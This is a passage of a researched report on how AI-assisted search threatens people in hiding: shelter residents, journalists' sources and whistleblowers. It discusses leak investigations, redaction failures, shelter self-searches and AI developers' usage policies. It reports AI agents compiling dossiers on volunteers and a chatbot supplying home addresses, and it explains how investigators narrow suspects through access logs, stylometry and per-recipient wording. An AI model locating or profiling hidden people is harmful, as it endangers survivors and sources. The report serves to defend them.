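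In the Flock cases, former partners have already used AI to trace women, because AI software reads the plates. But the officers in the cases described above searched for cars or people they could already name, and did not ask a language model to work out where someone had gone. The evidence that language models can do this comes from tests, such as the agents that wrote dossiers on volunteers and Futurism's requests to Grok for home addresses. Tracing someone with a chatbot would also be harder to discover. Flock's logs let women, reporters and investigators see who had searched for a plate, but a survivor cannot check what her ex-husband asked a chatbot.

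### Secret shelters and shelters with a public address

Many shelters have relied on secret addresses since the 1970s. Such a secret is difficult to keep for years because the number of former residents who know it keeps growing. A shelter that takes in 200 women a year will have shared its address with 2,000 women after a decade. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it to someone dangerous, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%, without counting staff, delivery drivers and children.

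Other shelters publish their address and focus on controlling who gets in. Blijf Groep, a Dutch organization, opened the Orange House in Alkmaar in 2011 as a recognizable building with visible security. The Sojourner Family Peace Center in Milwaukee has a public address and shares its building with police and other services. Such shelters rely on locked entrances, cameras, staff who know which men are dangerous, and police who know the building. They also plan with each resident for particular risks, such as the walk to work or a custody handover. Because the address is public, relatives can visit and women who need help can find the shelter.

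If a shelter's address is public, an abuser can wait outside and follow his wife when she goes out, and a guard at the entrance can't protect her at a bus stop a mile away. Dutch services therefore still send the women at highest risk to secret locations. This makes secret and public shelters hard to compare, because the secret ones could record more attacks even if secrecy worked well. A fair evaluation would have to match women by risk and follow up with them after they leave, since many attacks happen away from the shelter.

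AI search makes it riskier for a shelter to rely on secrecy alone, because a resident's photo of a room may be enough to locate the building. A secret shelter therefore also needs good locks and a police contact. But a shelter that publishes its address can regain its secrecy only by moving.

### The cost of staying hidden

A woman who tries to leave few traces has to give up parts of ordinary life. *Brokering Safety* describes victims who delete their accounts, avoid professional networks, turn down opportunities and even stop voting. Julia told Dodds that she no longer makes new friends and rarely goes out, and she pays for data removal and temporary phone numbers although she doesn't earn much. Removal services alone cost $20 to $250 a year. Some survivors may also avoid legal help because brokers trade court records, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024).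 A woman who stays out of court may not get the protection order that would let her close the school file.

Giving up work can also be dangerous. Molina and colleagues found that women without a job faced a higher risk of violence during separation. Their data can't show that the lack of a job caused the violence, but a woman without an income has fewer ways to stay away from an abusive partner. The nurse needs a license to practice, and anyone can look up nurses by name in state registers. Leaving the profession would remove only that one trace, and she would lose most of her income.

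Some protections cost much less. British voters at risk can register anonymously, which keeps their name and address off the electoral register, if they have a court order or a statement from an approved official, such as a senior police officer or a refuge manager. Australia lets "silent electors" remove their address from the roll, but their name still appears. WESNET, an Australian network of women's services, gives survivors free smartphones through local support workers, so they can leave a monitored phone behind and still call for help.

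Advocates in all three countries generally plan with each woman individually, because a precaution that protects one woman can isolate another. The nurse's daughter, for example, can keep swimming if the club leaves her out of its published results, and the grandmother can keep the medal picture on her kitchen wall.

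## Can journalists' sources and whistleblowers still stay anonymous?

Sources and whistleblowers can usually still stay anonymous to the public, but they have much less protection from an employer or government that knows who had the information. A company looking for a leaker starts with its own staff list, and its computers record who opened or printed a file and who joined a call. Such records exposed leakers long before language models existed. AI makes it easier to read all of them and to compare the suspects' writing with the leaked or reported text.

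### How a list of suspects shrinks

Suppose a newspaper article quotes a company's internal memo, a remark from the meeting where managers discussed it, and two paragraphs that an anonymous employee wrote to the reporter. The company has 5,000 employees, but it sent the memo only to a unit of 40 people. Its document system shows that 12 of them opened the file, and its calendar shows that 3 of those 12 attended the meeting.

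| What the company checks | Employees left | Bits removed | Chance that an employee whose style matches is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff list | 5,000 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Who received the memo | 40 | 7.0 | 17% |
| Who opened it | 12 | 1.7 | 42% |
| Who attended the meeting | 3 | 2.0 | 80% |

The last column assumes a program that recognizes the source's writing style 80% of the time and mistakes an innocent employee's writing for the source's 10% of the time. These figures are invented, and they are better than the best scores in the German fan-fiction test. As in the earlier Glassdoor example, a match means little in a large group, but a match among three suspects would probably be right.

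The short list may still leave out the real source, who could have read the memo on a colleague's screen or heard about the remark at lunch. If each of the three checks independently has a 10% chance of excluding the source, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that the source is not on the list. A program that always names the closest match would then accuse an innocent person.

When a leak contains one or two distinctive facts, a company can work out by hand who knew them. A long article may contain 30, each known to a different group of people, and finding out who knew all of them could mean reading thousands of mailboxes and chat logs. An AI agent with access to those systems could probably do it in hours. No employer is publicly known to have done this, but the agents that wrote dossiers on volunteers combined scattered facts in much the same way, using only public sources.

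### What an encrypted drop box protects

Some newsrooms accept documents through systems that hide the sender's identity even from the journalists. The best known is SecureDrop, free software maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit. A source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which routes the connection through several volunteers' computers so that no single one can link the source to the newsroom. The page gives the source a random code name that also works as a login for reading replies. The newsroom's own server encrypts uploads, and a journalist decrypts them on a computer that never goes online. The newsroom never needs the source's name, email address or phone number, so nobody can steal those details from it or demand them in court.

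SecureDrop protects only the delivery of a file. It can't undo what the source did earlier, such as opening the file at work, and it has no effect on what the newspaper publishes.

The case of Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, shows that mailing a document may not keep a source anonymous. In 2017 she mailed a classified report to The Intercept, a news site. According to the FBI's affidavit, a reporter showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. An audit found that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. The affidavit doesn't mention the tiny yellow dots that many color printers add to each page, but outside experts found them on the published copy and read the printer's serial number and the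 date of printing from them.

Companies can also deliberately mark each employee's copy of a message so that a leaked copy can be traced. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff what looked like the same email, with one or two spaces after each sentence in a pattern unique to each person. Thirteen such gaps allow 8,192 patterns (2¹³), enough to give each of 5,000 employees a different one.

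Retyping the email removes any identifying spacing, but the company could vary the wording instead, using "begin" in some copies and "start" in others. If a newspaper quotes a sentence containing three such choices, the company can narrow 5,000 suspects to 625, or a unit of 40 to 5. A language model could quickly write thousands of slightly different versions, which would be tedious to do by hand.

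An article can narrow the list of possible sources even if it quotes nothing. If it attributes a claim to "a person who attended the meeting," the company can check the attendance record.

### Recent leak investigations in the United States

From 2021, US Justice Department policy broadly barred prosecutors from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants against journalists in leak investigations. The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) rescinded those limits on May 2, 2025, on the grounds that they had "unduly hindered" efforts to subpoena journalists. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that Congress had never enacted the limits or passed a federal shield law, so a new administration was free to drop them. Sources who relied on the policy in 2024 have lost its protection, even for messages they sent at the time.

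The new rule still describes such demands as "extraordinary measures", and the Attorney General must approve nearly all of them. Prosecutors should first try to get the information elsewhere, negotiate with the journalist and keep the request narrow. If they get the records from a phone or internet company, they can wait up to 45 days after receiving them to tell the journalist, and the Attorney General can extend this by another 45 days. The rule also allows search warrants over leaks of unclassified information, as a magistrate judge observed in *In re Natanson search Opinion and order* (2026).

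That opinion concerned Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covers the Trump administration's changes to the federal government. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched her home and took her phone, two laptops, a sports watch, an audio recorder and an external drive, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called it the first US search of a reporter's home in a national security leak case.

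The agents were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor with top-secret clearance, whom they had arrested six days earlier. Prosecutors have since charged him with disclosing classified information to Natanson. According to The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026), he allegedly pasted screenshots of a classified report into a Word document before printing it at work, which would keep the report's name out of the printer's records. But his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages.

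The FBI then compared his activity with the newspaper's articles. *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Johnson, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, lists five *Post* articles that appeared one to six days after Perez-Lugones had viewed or printed the matching reports. One article quoted three of a report's four bullet points and left out the one he had made illegible when he cropped his screenshot. The omission alone is modest evidence, because a newspaper that dropped one of the four at random would drop that one a quarter of the time.

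Each additional leak makes a source easier to identify. Suppose 5% of an agency's 5,000 employees had opened the relevant report shortly before each article. One article would leave 250 suspects, two would leave about a dozen, and after three the expected number of innocent suspects would be below one. The real list would shrink more slowly, because people on the same team open the same reports. Even so, a source who leaks once is much safer than one who leaks five times to the same reporter.

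Perez-Lugones and Natanson had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set their messages to disappear after a day. When agents stopped Perez-Lugones outside his home, he agreed to let them search his phone and unlocked it. Recent messages were still on the phone, and the contact card identified Natanson as a *Post* reporter.

To protect her sources, Natanson renamed her Signal chats by agency, kept notes on an encrypted drive and never wrote down names. She had described these habits in an article, which the FBI cited in its request for the warrant. She also asked government employees to send a picture of their ID, which guards against impostors but briefly puts a source's name and face on the reporter's phone.

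The search put many other people at risk. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources in over 120 agencies and their branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The magistrate judge had approved a warrant only for records relating to Perez-Lugones, after rejecting earlier versions partly because the government seemed to be collecting information about Natanson's sources. In February he ruled that the court, rather than a Justice Department team, would search the devices. He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a federal law restricting searches of journalists. A district judge upheld the ruling in May, noting that perhaps only a handful of documents were relevant, compared with more than a thousand that were not.

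After an article revealed a top-secret military operation, the government also obtained an order for 18 months of journalists' records from LinkedIn. *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court told the lower court to narrow the order. The journalists had reported nearly 1,000 stories in those 18 months, and the order would have exposed every confidential source they had dealt with on LinkedIn. The judges did not cancel it, because they accepted that the government may protect national security information. An Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *Court Says Trump Can't Use Leaks To Justify Spying* (2026) adds that a secrecy order had barred LinkedIn for a year from telling anyone about the demand, so the journalists and their sources, who didn't know about it, could not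 object.

Other demands have been withdrawn or challenged in court. In July 2026 the government withdrew subpoenas that would have forced three *New York Times* reporters to testify about their sources for articles on a presidential jet given by Qatar, after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*). The journalist Tim Burke is suing over a search of months of his emails, messages and files, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*.

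There is no documented use of AI to find the source in any of these cases. The evidence against Perez-Lugones came from logs, stored printouts, someone who saw him taking notes, and a phone he unlocked. AI would matter more once investigators had a reporter's files. Matching 18 months of contacts with 1,000 articles might take them weeks, but an AI agent could do it in a day. It could also use the jobs and dates in the notes to identify sources whose names the reporter never wrote down. Staff at U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement already worry that the agency's ZeroFox software could expose whistleblowers, though Loftus found no evidence of such use.

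### Confidential and anonymous reporting

Most people who report wrongdoing go to their employer or a regulator, not to a newspaper. The recipient of a confidential report knows the writer's name and promises not to pass it on, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know the name. A careless or corrupt official, a hacked database or a court order can expose a confidential whistleblower. An anonymous whistleblower's name isn't on file, but the details in her report can still identify her.

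The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, relies mainly on confidentiality. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The staff who handle a report may not reveal the writer's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone else without her explicit consent. The protection of identifying information matters most here, because a manager who learns that the writer attended a three-person meeting may be able to work out who she is.

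The directive allows EU or national law to require disclosure of a whistleblower's identity in investigations and court proceedings, partly to protect the rights of the accused. The authority must normally warn the whistleblower in writing first. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously still qualifies for protection if her employer later identifies her and retaliates.

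US securities law offers a compromise between the two. A whistleblower can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without giving her name if a lawyer checks her identity, keeps a form she has signed, and submits the report for her. If the case brings in more than $1 million in penalties, she can receive 10–30% of the money the government collects, but she must tell the SEC who she is before it pays her. Until then, her name is in her lawyer's files, which legal privilege helps protect, and not in a government database that hackers could copy.

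A lawyer can also remove identifying details before filing, but cannot control what the company infers from the investigation. If the SEC first requests a spreadsheet that only four people have opened, the company can narrow its suspects to those four.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who says her company punished her for reporting usually has to show that the company knew or suspected she had reported. The EU directive makes this easier. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its actions.

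### Cleaning a report without emptying it

Dimitri Staufer, Frank Pallas and Bettina Berendt built a tool to help whistleblowers stay anonymous and described it in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (2024). The tool first rates how likely each word or phrase is to identify the writer, and the writer can correct the ratings. It then removes the riskiest terms or replaces them with more general ones. This leaves broken sentences, so a language model trained for paraphrasing rewrites them fluently in a neutral style.

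The researchers tried the tool on human rights court cases and on passages of a real whistleblower's testimony. They measured its protection using film reviews by 62 people. A program identified the right reviewer 98.81% of the time before the tool cleaned the reviews and 31.22% of the time afterwards. The cleaned reviews kept up to 73.1% of their original meaning, according to an automatic measure.

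The 31% figure is still about 19 times the success rate of guessing among 62 people. An employee's report also contains inside knowledge that a film review does not, so her employer could identify her even if the tool had removed her style completely. The test also predates the language models that now recognize writers from a single text. It shows that a tool can disguise style and blur some details, but it is weak evidence that a whistleblower would be safe from her own company.

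Later tests on interview transcripts, including those in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, also suggested that the details are the larger problem. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), a study of Swiss court decisions, helps to explain why. Its language models could name people in masked Wikipedia articles, but with the court decisions they succeeded only in cases the researchers had already solved by hand, and only when given carefully chosen news articles about those cases. Without the articles, the models lacked the outside text they needed to identify people. An employer already has such text in its emails, calendars and minutes, and agents can now search the web for it.

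Removing more details protects the writer but can leave the investigator with nothing to check. In this invented example, one employee reports the same misconduct in three ways.

| Report | Who could have written it | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "After the April 2 meeting, the head of sales told the three of us to book the March returns in April." | 3 people | Question the head of sales and check the entries |
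| "Goods that customers returned in March appear in the April accounts." | About 40 people who can see the accounts or the warehouse records | Compare the two sets of records |
| "The company's accounts are misleading." | Any of 5,000 employees | Almost nothing |

The second version leaves out how the writer knows, but it is nearly as useful as the first because it points to evidence that exists apart from her. Some misconduct can't be reported this way. If a manager made a threat or a sexual remark with only one other person in the room, any report specific enough to investigate identifies that person.

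Investigators can also ask for more details later, because many reporting systems give the writer a code to read and answer questions anonymously. Each answer shrinks the group of people who could have written the report, so two answers that each halve a list of 40 would leave 10. An intake officer should therefore ask only what the next step of the investigation requires, and let the writer refuse to answer. Investigators can also hide what they are looking for by requesting six months of returns from several units instead of the March returns from one.

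### When two copies hide different things

A company investigating a complaint may also give the accused manager, a court and an insurer copies redacted by different people. If one copy hides the writer's department and another hides the date, someone who obtains both copies can learn both details.

The *New York Times* ran into this effect on a huge scale in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which it searched with AI. By the newspaper's count, the January 2026 release contained about three million pages, many of them repeats of earlier releases. Its engineers wanted to hide those repeats so that reporters would see only new material. As *Epstein Files Engine* explains, they turned each page into one embedding of its text and a second set of numbers describing its appearance, and then scored each pair of pages:

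score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

The system treated two pages as duplicates if their combined text and visual similarity score reached 0.92. For example, a pair with a text similarity of 0.95 and a visual similarity of 0.85 would score 0.93. After checking 400 pairs by hand, the engineers estimated that the system caught 86% of the real duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were exact duplicates. Some of the other flagged pairs were copies of the same page with different parts blacked out, and reading both copies together revealed names and details that one of them hid.

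Reporters also used the search engine to try to identify the author of an anonymous document. It found similar writing elsewhere in the files where the author's name was not redacted. The paper doesn't report whether anyone confirmed the match.

Uneven redaction used to be much safer because few people would find the mistake. If a name appears on 200 pages and redactors have a 99% chance of catching it on each one, the chance that they miss it at least once is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The odds were the same before AI, but reading three million pages at one a minute would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The *Times* engine answered reporters' questions in minutes. beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers* lists public databases that let other people search the same files, including one with about 2.8 million pages.

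Most whistleblowers appear in relatively few documents, but the people who accuse or defend them in court may read every one. One person should therefore redact all copies of a complaint from a single master version and, before releasing another copy, compare it with everything already released. AI can help with that comparison.

### What newsrooms can change

A newspaper can protect a source's anonymity by paraphrasing a leaked document instead of quoting it. This removes any marks that an employer hid in the wording, as long as the paraphrase doesn't follow the original sentence by sentence. If the exact words matter, the newspaper can retype them instead of publishing an image of the page, which removes creases, printer dots and unusual spacing. But readers can't check a paraphrase against the document, and officials can deny it more easily. Reporters can reduce that problem by getting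 the same facts from a second source, which also gives investigators two possible explanations for the leak.

Checking a document's authenticity needs the same care as publishing it. A reporter can describe the contents to the agency instead of sending a copy, which might have kept the creases in Winner's document from exposing her leak. Reporters can also ask a source how many people knew each fact and leave out those that only a few people knew.

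Delaying publication helps protect a source when more people keep opening the leaked document. If 12 employees open a memo in the first three days and 60 within two months, a newspaper that waits the two months gives its source 48 more people to hide among. Waiting doesn't help if a record shows who printed the memo, and it may be unacceptable if the article concerns a continuing danger to the public.

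Newsrooms' own AI tools can also expose sources. The *Times* ran the chat interface for its search engine on its own system, but stored and searched the files with Google's services. This was reasonable because the files were public. If a newsroom handled a leaked memo the same way, Google would hold a copy, and the government could demand it, as it demanded the journalists' records from LinkedIn.

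### What employers and lawmakers can change

The EU directive allows an employer to hire a law firm or an independent ombudsman to receive reports. The company then doesn't hold the original text, and its managers see only what the outsider passes on. A well-run outside office can remove identifying details from a report and combine it with others on the same subject before anyone at the company reads it. This doesn't help if the company, which pays the outsider, can pressure it for the name, so the contract should forbid the company from asking. Employees also need to report from their own devices, because a company's network can record who visited the reporting page.

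Companies that give staff AI assistants with access to email, chats and documents should stop managers from using them to search for whistleblowers. The safest way is to keep complaint files out of the assistant's reach, since a filter on questions would miss indirect ones, such as a request for a list of everyone who questioned the March accounts. The company should also log such searches and give the log to someone the accused manager doesn't control. Logs from police license-plate systems have helped expose officers who stalked women, but usually only after a woman had complained.

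None of these measures stops a manager from copying the complaint into a chatbot on a personal phone to find out who wrote it. The company has no record of that search, so the remaining deterrent is a penalty if the manager is caught.

The EU directive requires member states to punish retaliation and breaches of confidentiality. Its list of punishable acts does not expressly include trying to find out who wrote a report, so someone who tries and fails may go unpunished unless national law goes further. In 2018, however, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior employee he had hired. Staley had asked the bank's security staff to find the author, so other people knew about the search, which failed.

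## What can every institution that hides people do now?

Every institution that hides people can search for its own clients as a pursuer would, remove the traces it finds, and plan what to do if a pursuer finds someone anyway. AI has made the search cheap, but removing traces still takes staff time, and moving a client quickly takes money. No known study has measured whether these steps keep people safer, so the case for them rests on what the search tools have found out about volunteers.

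### Deciding who the searcher is

Before searching, staff should write down what the pursuer already knows, which tools he can use, who would help him and how much he can spend. The client usually knows most of this. The nurse can list what her husband remembers about her, and she may mention that his brother is a police officer. Staff should then add license-plate cameras to the list of his tools.

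When an institution tests whether someone can be found, a search that starts with only a name shows what a stranger could find, but few pursuers are strangers. Some also have better tools than the institution. Clearview AI, the face search company, is testing a tool that goes from a face match to possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, as Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. A witness protection program can check what a corrupt officer would find with such a tool, but a shelter can't. The shelter should record that it couldn't run this search, because finding nothing with public tools doesn't show that a pursuer with better tools would also find nothing.

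### What self-search costs

An AI agent could search for 200 clients for about $20,000, based on the average of about $100 per dossier in the volunteer study by Paleka and colleagues. Human investigators would cost about $432,000 at $72 an hour if each search took 30 hours, as the volunteers guessed. The gap is smaller using the actual costs in that study, where investigators charged $284 per person and the agent with the larger budget cost $70. At those rates, searching for 200 clients would cost $56,800 with investigators and $14,000 with the agent. An institution would also have to build or buy an agent, since the researchers did not release theirs.

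Acting on the results takes more work than the search. Reading a dossier of 12,800 words takes about 50 minutes, so reading 200 would take about 170 hours. If each contained 11 findings that needed action, the median number that surprised the volunteers, and each finding took an hour, staff would need another 2,200 hours, more than a year of one person's work. They would have to repeat some of this work whenever new traces appeared or agents improved. Testing only whether the agent can find where the client lives now saves much of that time.

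The client should agree to the search and read the resulting dossier before staff do. It can expose family secrets that a shelter worker doesn't need to know, and a false accusation in it could turn staff against the client. The institution should destroy the dossier after listing the traces to close, because a folder of 200 dossiers would be worth more to a thief than the shelter's address.

### How a self-search can expose a client

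When staff type a client's name into a commercial AI service, they create a record outside the institution. If a shelter's staff search for 200 women from one account, the account's history is a list of the shelter's clients, and it shows where any women the agent found are living.

Many people type personal details into AI services despite distrusting them. Vogt (2026), in *Vogt am Freitag*, cites a survey by the Swiss comparison site Comparis in which four in ten people did not trust AI providers to meet data protection standards, while 70% of AI users had entered personal data. Careful organizations can overlook the problem too. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a study that had safeguards for consent and anonymity, in which participants used their own accounts to talk to an AI interviewer. The outside platform processed everything they typed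 and may have kept it, depending on its policies and each person's settings. The study's instructions did not explain this in detail, and the researchers recommend that future studies do.

A search is safer when it starts from what the pursuer knows. Staff give the agent that information and the client's old name, but never the new name or address, and compare the answer with the real address themselves. The new name and address then stay out of the AI service's records unless the agent finds them. Adding 200 consenting volunteers would hide which names belong to clients, but it would double the bill to $40,000, and anyone who obtained the list would still know that half the names on it were clients.

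| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the institution's own computer | An AI company receiving the client's details | Search engines and websites still receive the agent's queries |
| A contract that forbids storage and training | The company lawfully keeping or reusing the details | Staff can't see whether the company complies, and a court can override the contract |
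| Deletion after each search | A later thief finding the record in the account | Backups, and anything the company has already passed on |

Local models are cheap to run once the institution has a suitable computer and someone to maintain it. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) compared agents that filled in an online survey. Commercially hosted agents cost between about $0.05 and $1.81 per run, while local models cost at most the electricity. Searching for a person takes far more steps than filling in a survey, so compiling a dossier would cost more.

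An institution can start by searching for a client with a local model, without telling any AI company about her. If the model finds her, a better one probably would too, and staff can deal with the information that exposed her. Local models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so a pursuer's model might still find a client the local one missed. The institution can reserve commercial services, used under contract, for clients in the greatest danger.

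Staff can also test whether an AI service deletes what they tell it before trusting it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits how five commercial AI agents, including ChatGPT and Claude, keep, retrieve and delete what users tell them. It uses invented people and fake accounts, and a shelter can do the same. A worker can describe an invented client, delete the conversation and ask about her in a new one. The service has failed if the details come back, but even if they don't, they may still be in the company's backups.

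US shelters that receive federal money should ask a lawyer before entering a client's name, because doing so may also count as a disclosure that needs her written consent.

### Why finding the traces is not enough

A pursuer needs only one trace to find a client, so the institution has to close them all. Suppose 30 separate traces could each reveal where a client lives, and staff have a 95% chance of finding and closing each one. The chance that they close all 30 is about 21% (0.95³⁰). Even at 99% per trace, about one client in four would have at least one left open.

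That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many traces identify a person only in combination. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes someone who posts a conference's acceptance email, with the identifying details masked, and says it is for a first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the writer's city, which has only one university. An agent can then search the conference's public list of accepted papers for that university. Deleting either post would make the search much harder. Staff should therefore begin with the traces that several routes to a person share, which for someone in hiding are often the ones that reveal her town.

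The owner of a page may refuse to remove it. *Poisoning the Well*, a 2026 blog post by the data-removal company Kanary, says that the company has sent over 5 million removal requests since 2020 and now meets more refusals, even for people whose lives depend on hiding their address. It also says that some data collectors have reclassified themselves as identity-verification or fraud-detection firms to get around privacy rules. Kanary's business benefits from this worry, and the post gives no refusal rate.

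A removal request can reveal where someone is. If it comes from a shelter's email address, the recipient learns that the woman has gone to a shelter. If the form asks for her current address to confirm her identity, the company may learn an address it didn't have. Staff should send requests from a neutral email address and include only details the page already shows.

### Planting false traces

An institution that can't remove true information about a person might try adding false information. Paleka and colleagues tested this on one volunteer. 爱范儿 reports that they planted small, reversible false details. A paper's acknowledgments thanked a girlfriend who did not exist, social media profiles gave a different birth year and home town, and the volunteer's LinkedIn page had slightly altered internship dates. The agent compared sources and described the pattern in its dossier as deliberate,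 mild obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend about 5% more.

One such decoy adds about $5 to the cost of a $100 dossier. If the effects of several decoys added up, an institution would need ten to raise a searcher's cost by half. The agent's suspicion may matter more than the added cost, since a gang looking for an informer would want to know that one of its associates had been planting false details.

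A test on one person proves little, because decoys that fool the agent half the time would still fail half of such tests. The volunteer's real history was also online, so the agent could check the false dates against the true ones. A false town might work better for a woman whose real town appears nowhere online, but nobody has published such a test.

There are also ethical reasons for caution about planting false records. A woman in hiding has no duty to be truthful with her violent husband about where she lives, but a false record on the open web misleads everyone who reads it. A made-up address may belong to a real family, who then find him at their door. A false entry on an official form can be a crime, and a landlord who notices contradictions may reject her as dishonest. Witness protection programs also create false records, but unlike shelters, they act under legal authority and answer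 to a government department. Kanary's techniques include creating noise with extra online profiles, but it describes its work on decoys as highly experimental. A shelter that plants false details should at least have the client's consent and use only details that point to no real person or home, such as a false hobby rather than a false address.

### Watching for signs of a search

Some pursuers reveal themselves by phoning a former employer, sending a friend request to a cousin or trying to reset the password of an old account. The institution should give the few relatives and schools that know about the client one number to call when this happens. But a pursuer who only reads public pages, or has an AI agent read them, may leave no sign that the institution can see.

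*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority could trace such an agent to its owner by planting a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material the agent touches. It lists harassment of a former partner among the abuses this could address. A shelter could perhaps supply a page for the marker, but it would need help from the police or the AI company, and the method would probably not work on a man running a model on his own computer. Websites can also look for automated collection of their pages. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* mentions this as a possible countermeasure but says effective ones are hard to find.

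Most warnings will be false. Suppose that in a given month someone is actively searching for 2 of an institution's 200 clients, and that a warning sign appears for 80% of the clients being searched for and 5% of the others. Staff would get about 1.6 real warnings and 10 false ones. If they moved a client after every warning, they would uproot about six people unnecessarily for each one who was being searched for. They should respond to a single sign with a less disruptive step, such as a phone call and a check of the client's locks, and save the move for stronger evidence.

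### Preparing to be found

An institution that relies on secrecy alone cannot protect a client once her pursuer knows the address. Her risk is the chance that he finds her multiplied by the chance that he then harms her. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 10% and 50%, which makes her risk 5%. A self-search that lowers the first chance to 7% reduces her risk to 3.5%. Preparing for his arrival in a way that halves the second chance reduces her risk to 2.5%, and the preparation also helps if he finds her by following a relative's car. Money spent on preparation may do more good than money spent on a second round of self-searches.

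A client who has to move quickly needs a place that is ready now, since a new lease might take three weeks and the pursuer might live two hours away. Keeping a flat empty at a rent of $1,500 a month costs $18,000 a year, nearly as much as 200 dossiers, but several shelters could share the flat. The client should also keep copies of her documents and know which belongings to leave behind, including any device the pursuer may have touched.

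A person in hiding can carry an alarm that calls the police and sends them her location. It works best if the police already know who is after her. But the alarm also gives them another record of her address, which is dangerous if the pursuer is an officer or has a friend who is one.

Protective orders let police act when an abuser appears, before he attacks. In the United States, a woman can get an order before she moves, and police in her new state must enforce it. If she registers the order there, federal law bars the new state from notifying him unless she asks it to. An order may not deter a man willing to go to prison, so it should never replace the move.

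The other institutions can plan the same way, but their responses will differ. An undercover officer, for example, needs a way to leave an operation at once, and a newspaper's source needs a lawyer who can take a call that day.

### Telling clients what to expect

Clients decide how to live partly based on what an institution tells them. If a shelter tells a woman that nobody can find her, she may see no harm in letting a colleague photograph her. If it tells her that AI can find anyone, she may go back to her husband because hiding seems pointless. The evidence supports neither statement, and no one can honestly give her a percentage, because the published success rates come from people who were not hiding.

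An institution can truthfully promise what it controls. A shelter worker might say: "We will never confirm that you are here. We can't stop other people from posting pictures of you. If he finds you, we will have you somewhere else by tomorrow night." The shelter should make the last promise only if it has an empty flat ready. It should also tell residents when its protection ends.

Institutions also need to tell clients when the risk of being found changes. Former residents who still rely on a shelter's 2020 promise of secrecy may not know that someone can now identify a building from a photograph of one of its rooms.

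### Who could pay, and who could run it

Police agencies can pay for self-search from the budgets that already fund false identities, but most shelters and small newsrooms can't afford it. In the United States, the Crime Victims Fund, which collects fines from federal offenders, already supports services for victims and could pay for self-search at shelters. Press-freedom foundations could do the same for newsrooms. AI companies could donate computing, but a shelter would then be sending its clients' details to the donor unless the model ran on the shelter's own machines. A levy on data brokers would charge the companies whose records cause part of the problem, but it would need a new law.

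Shelters that shared a service wouldn't each have to hire their own expert. The National Network to End Domestic Violence already advises American shelters on technology, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains SecureDrop for newsrooms, so both could add self-search. A single service for all five institutions would be a mistake, because some of them hide people from one another. A police force that protects undercover officers may also be looking for a newspaper's source, and a woman hiding from a police officer can't trust a service that his colleagues run.

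A shared service doesn't need the shelters' client lists, and holding them all would make it a very attractive target. It can supply the software and train the staff while each shelter keeps its own names and results. Shelters would report only how an agent found someone, such as through a school newsletter or a particular people-search site, so that others could check the same source without learning who was exposed.

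## What can AI developers do to prevent the search?

AI developers can make it slower, more expensive and riskier to find a hidden person with their services, but they can't stop someone who runs a model on his own computer. They can set terms of use, train models to refuse, limit tools and data, monitor accounts, check the identity of people who use risky features, and run tests before release. Most of these measures work better against someone searching for thousands of people than against a violent husband searching for one.

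### What the rules forbid

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a service. The company can close the account of anyone who breaks the policy and train the model to refuse what it forbids. Companies revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company | Document | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, October 2025 | Profiling or monitoring people, or spreading their private information, without their authorization; face recognition databases without consent |
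| Anthropic | Usage policy, September 2025 | Collecting private contact details or biometric data without permission |
| Google | Generative AI policy, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Meta | Terms for its AI services, as reported in October 2026 | Violating people's privacy; surveillance |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Violating a person's privacy |

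All five policies would forbid the husband's search for the nurse. But a policy works only if the company notices the violation, and the threat of losing a chatbot account would do little to deter a man who ignores a protection order.

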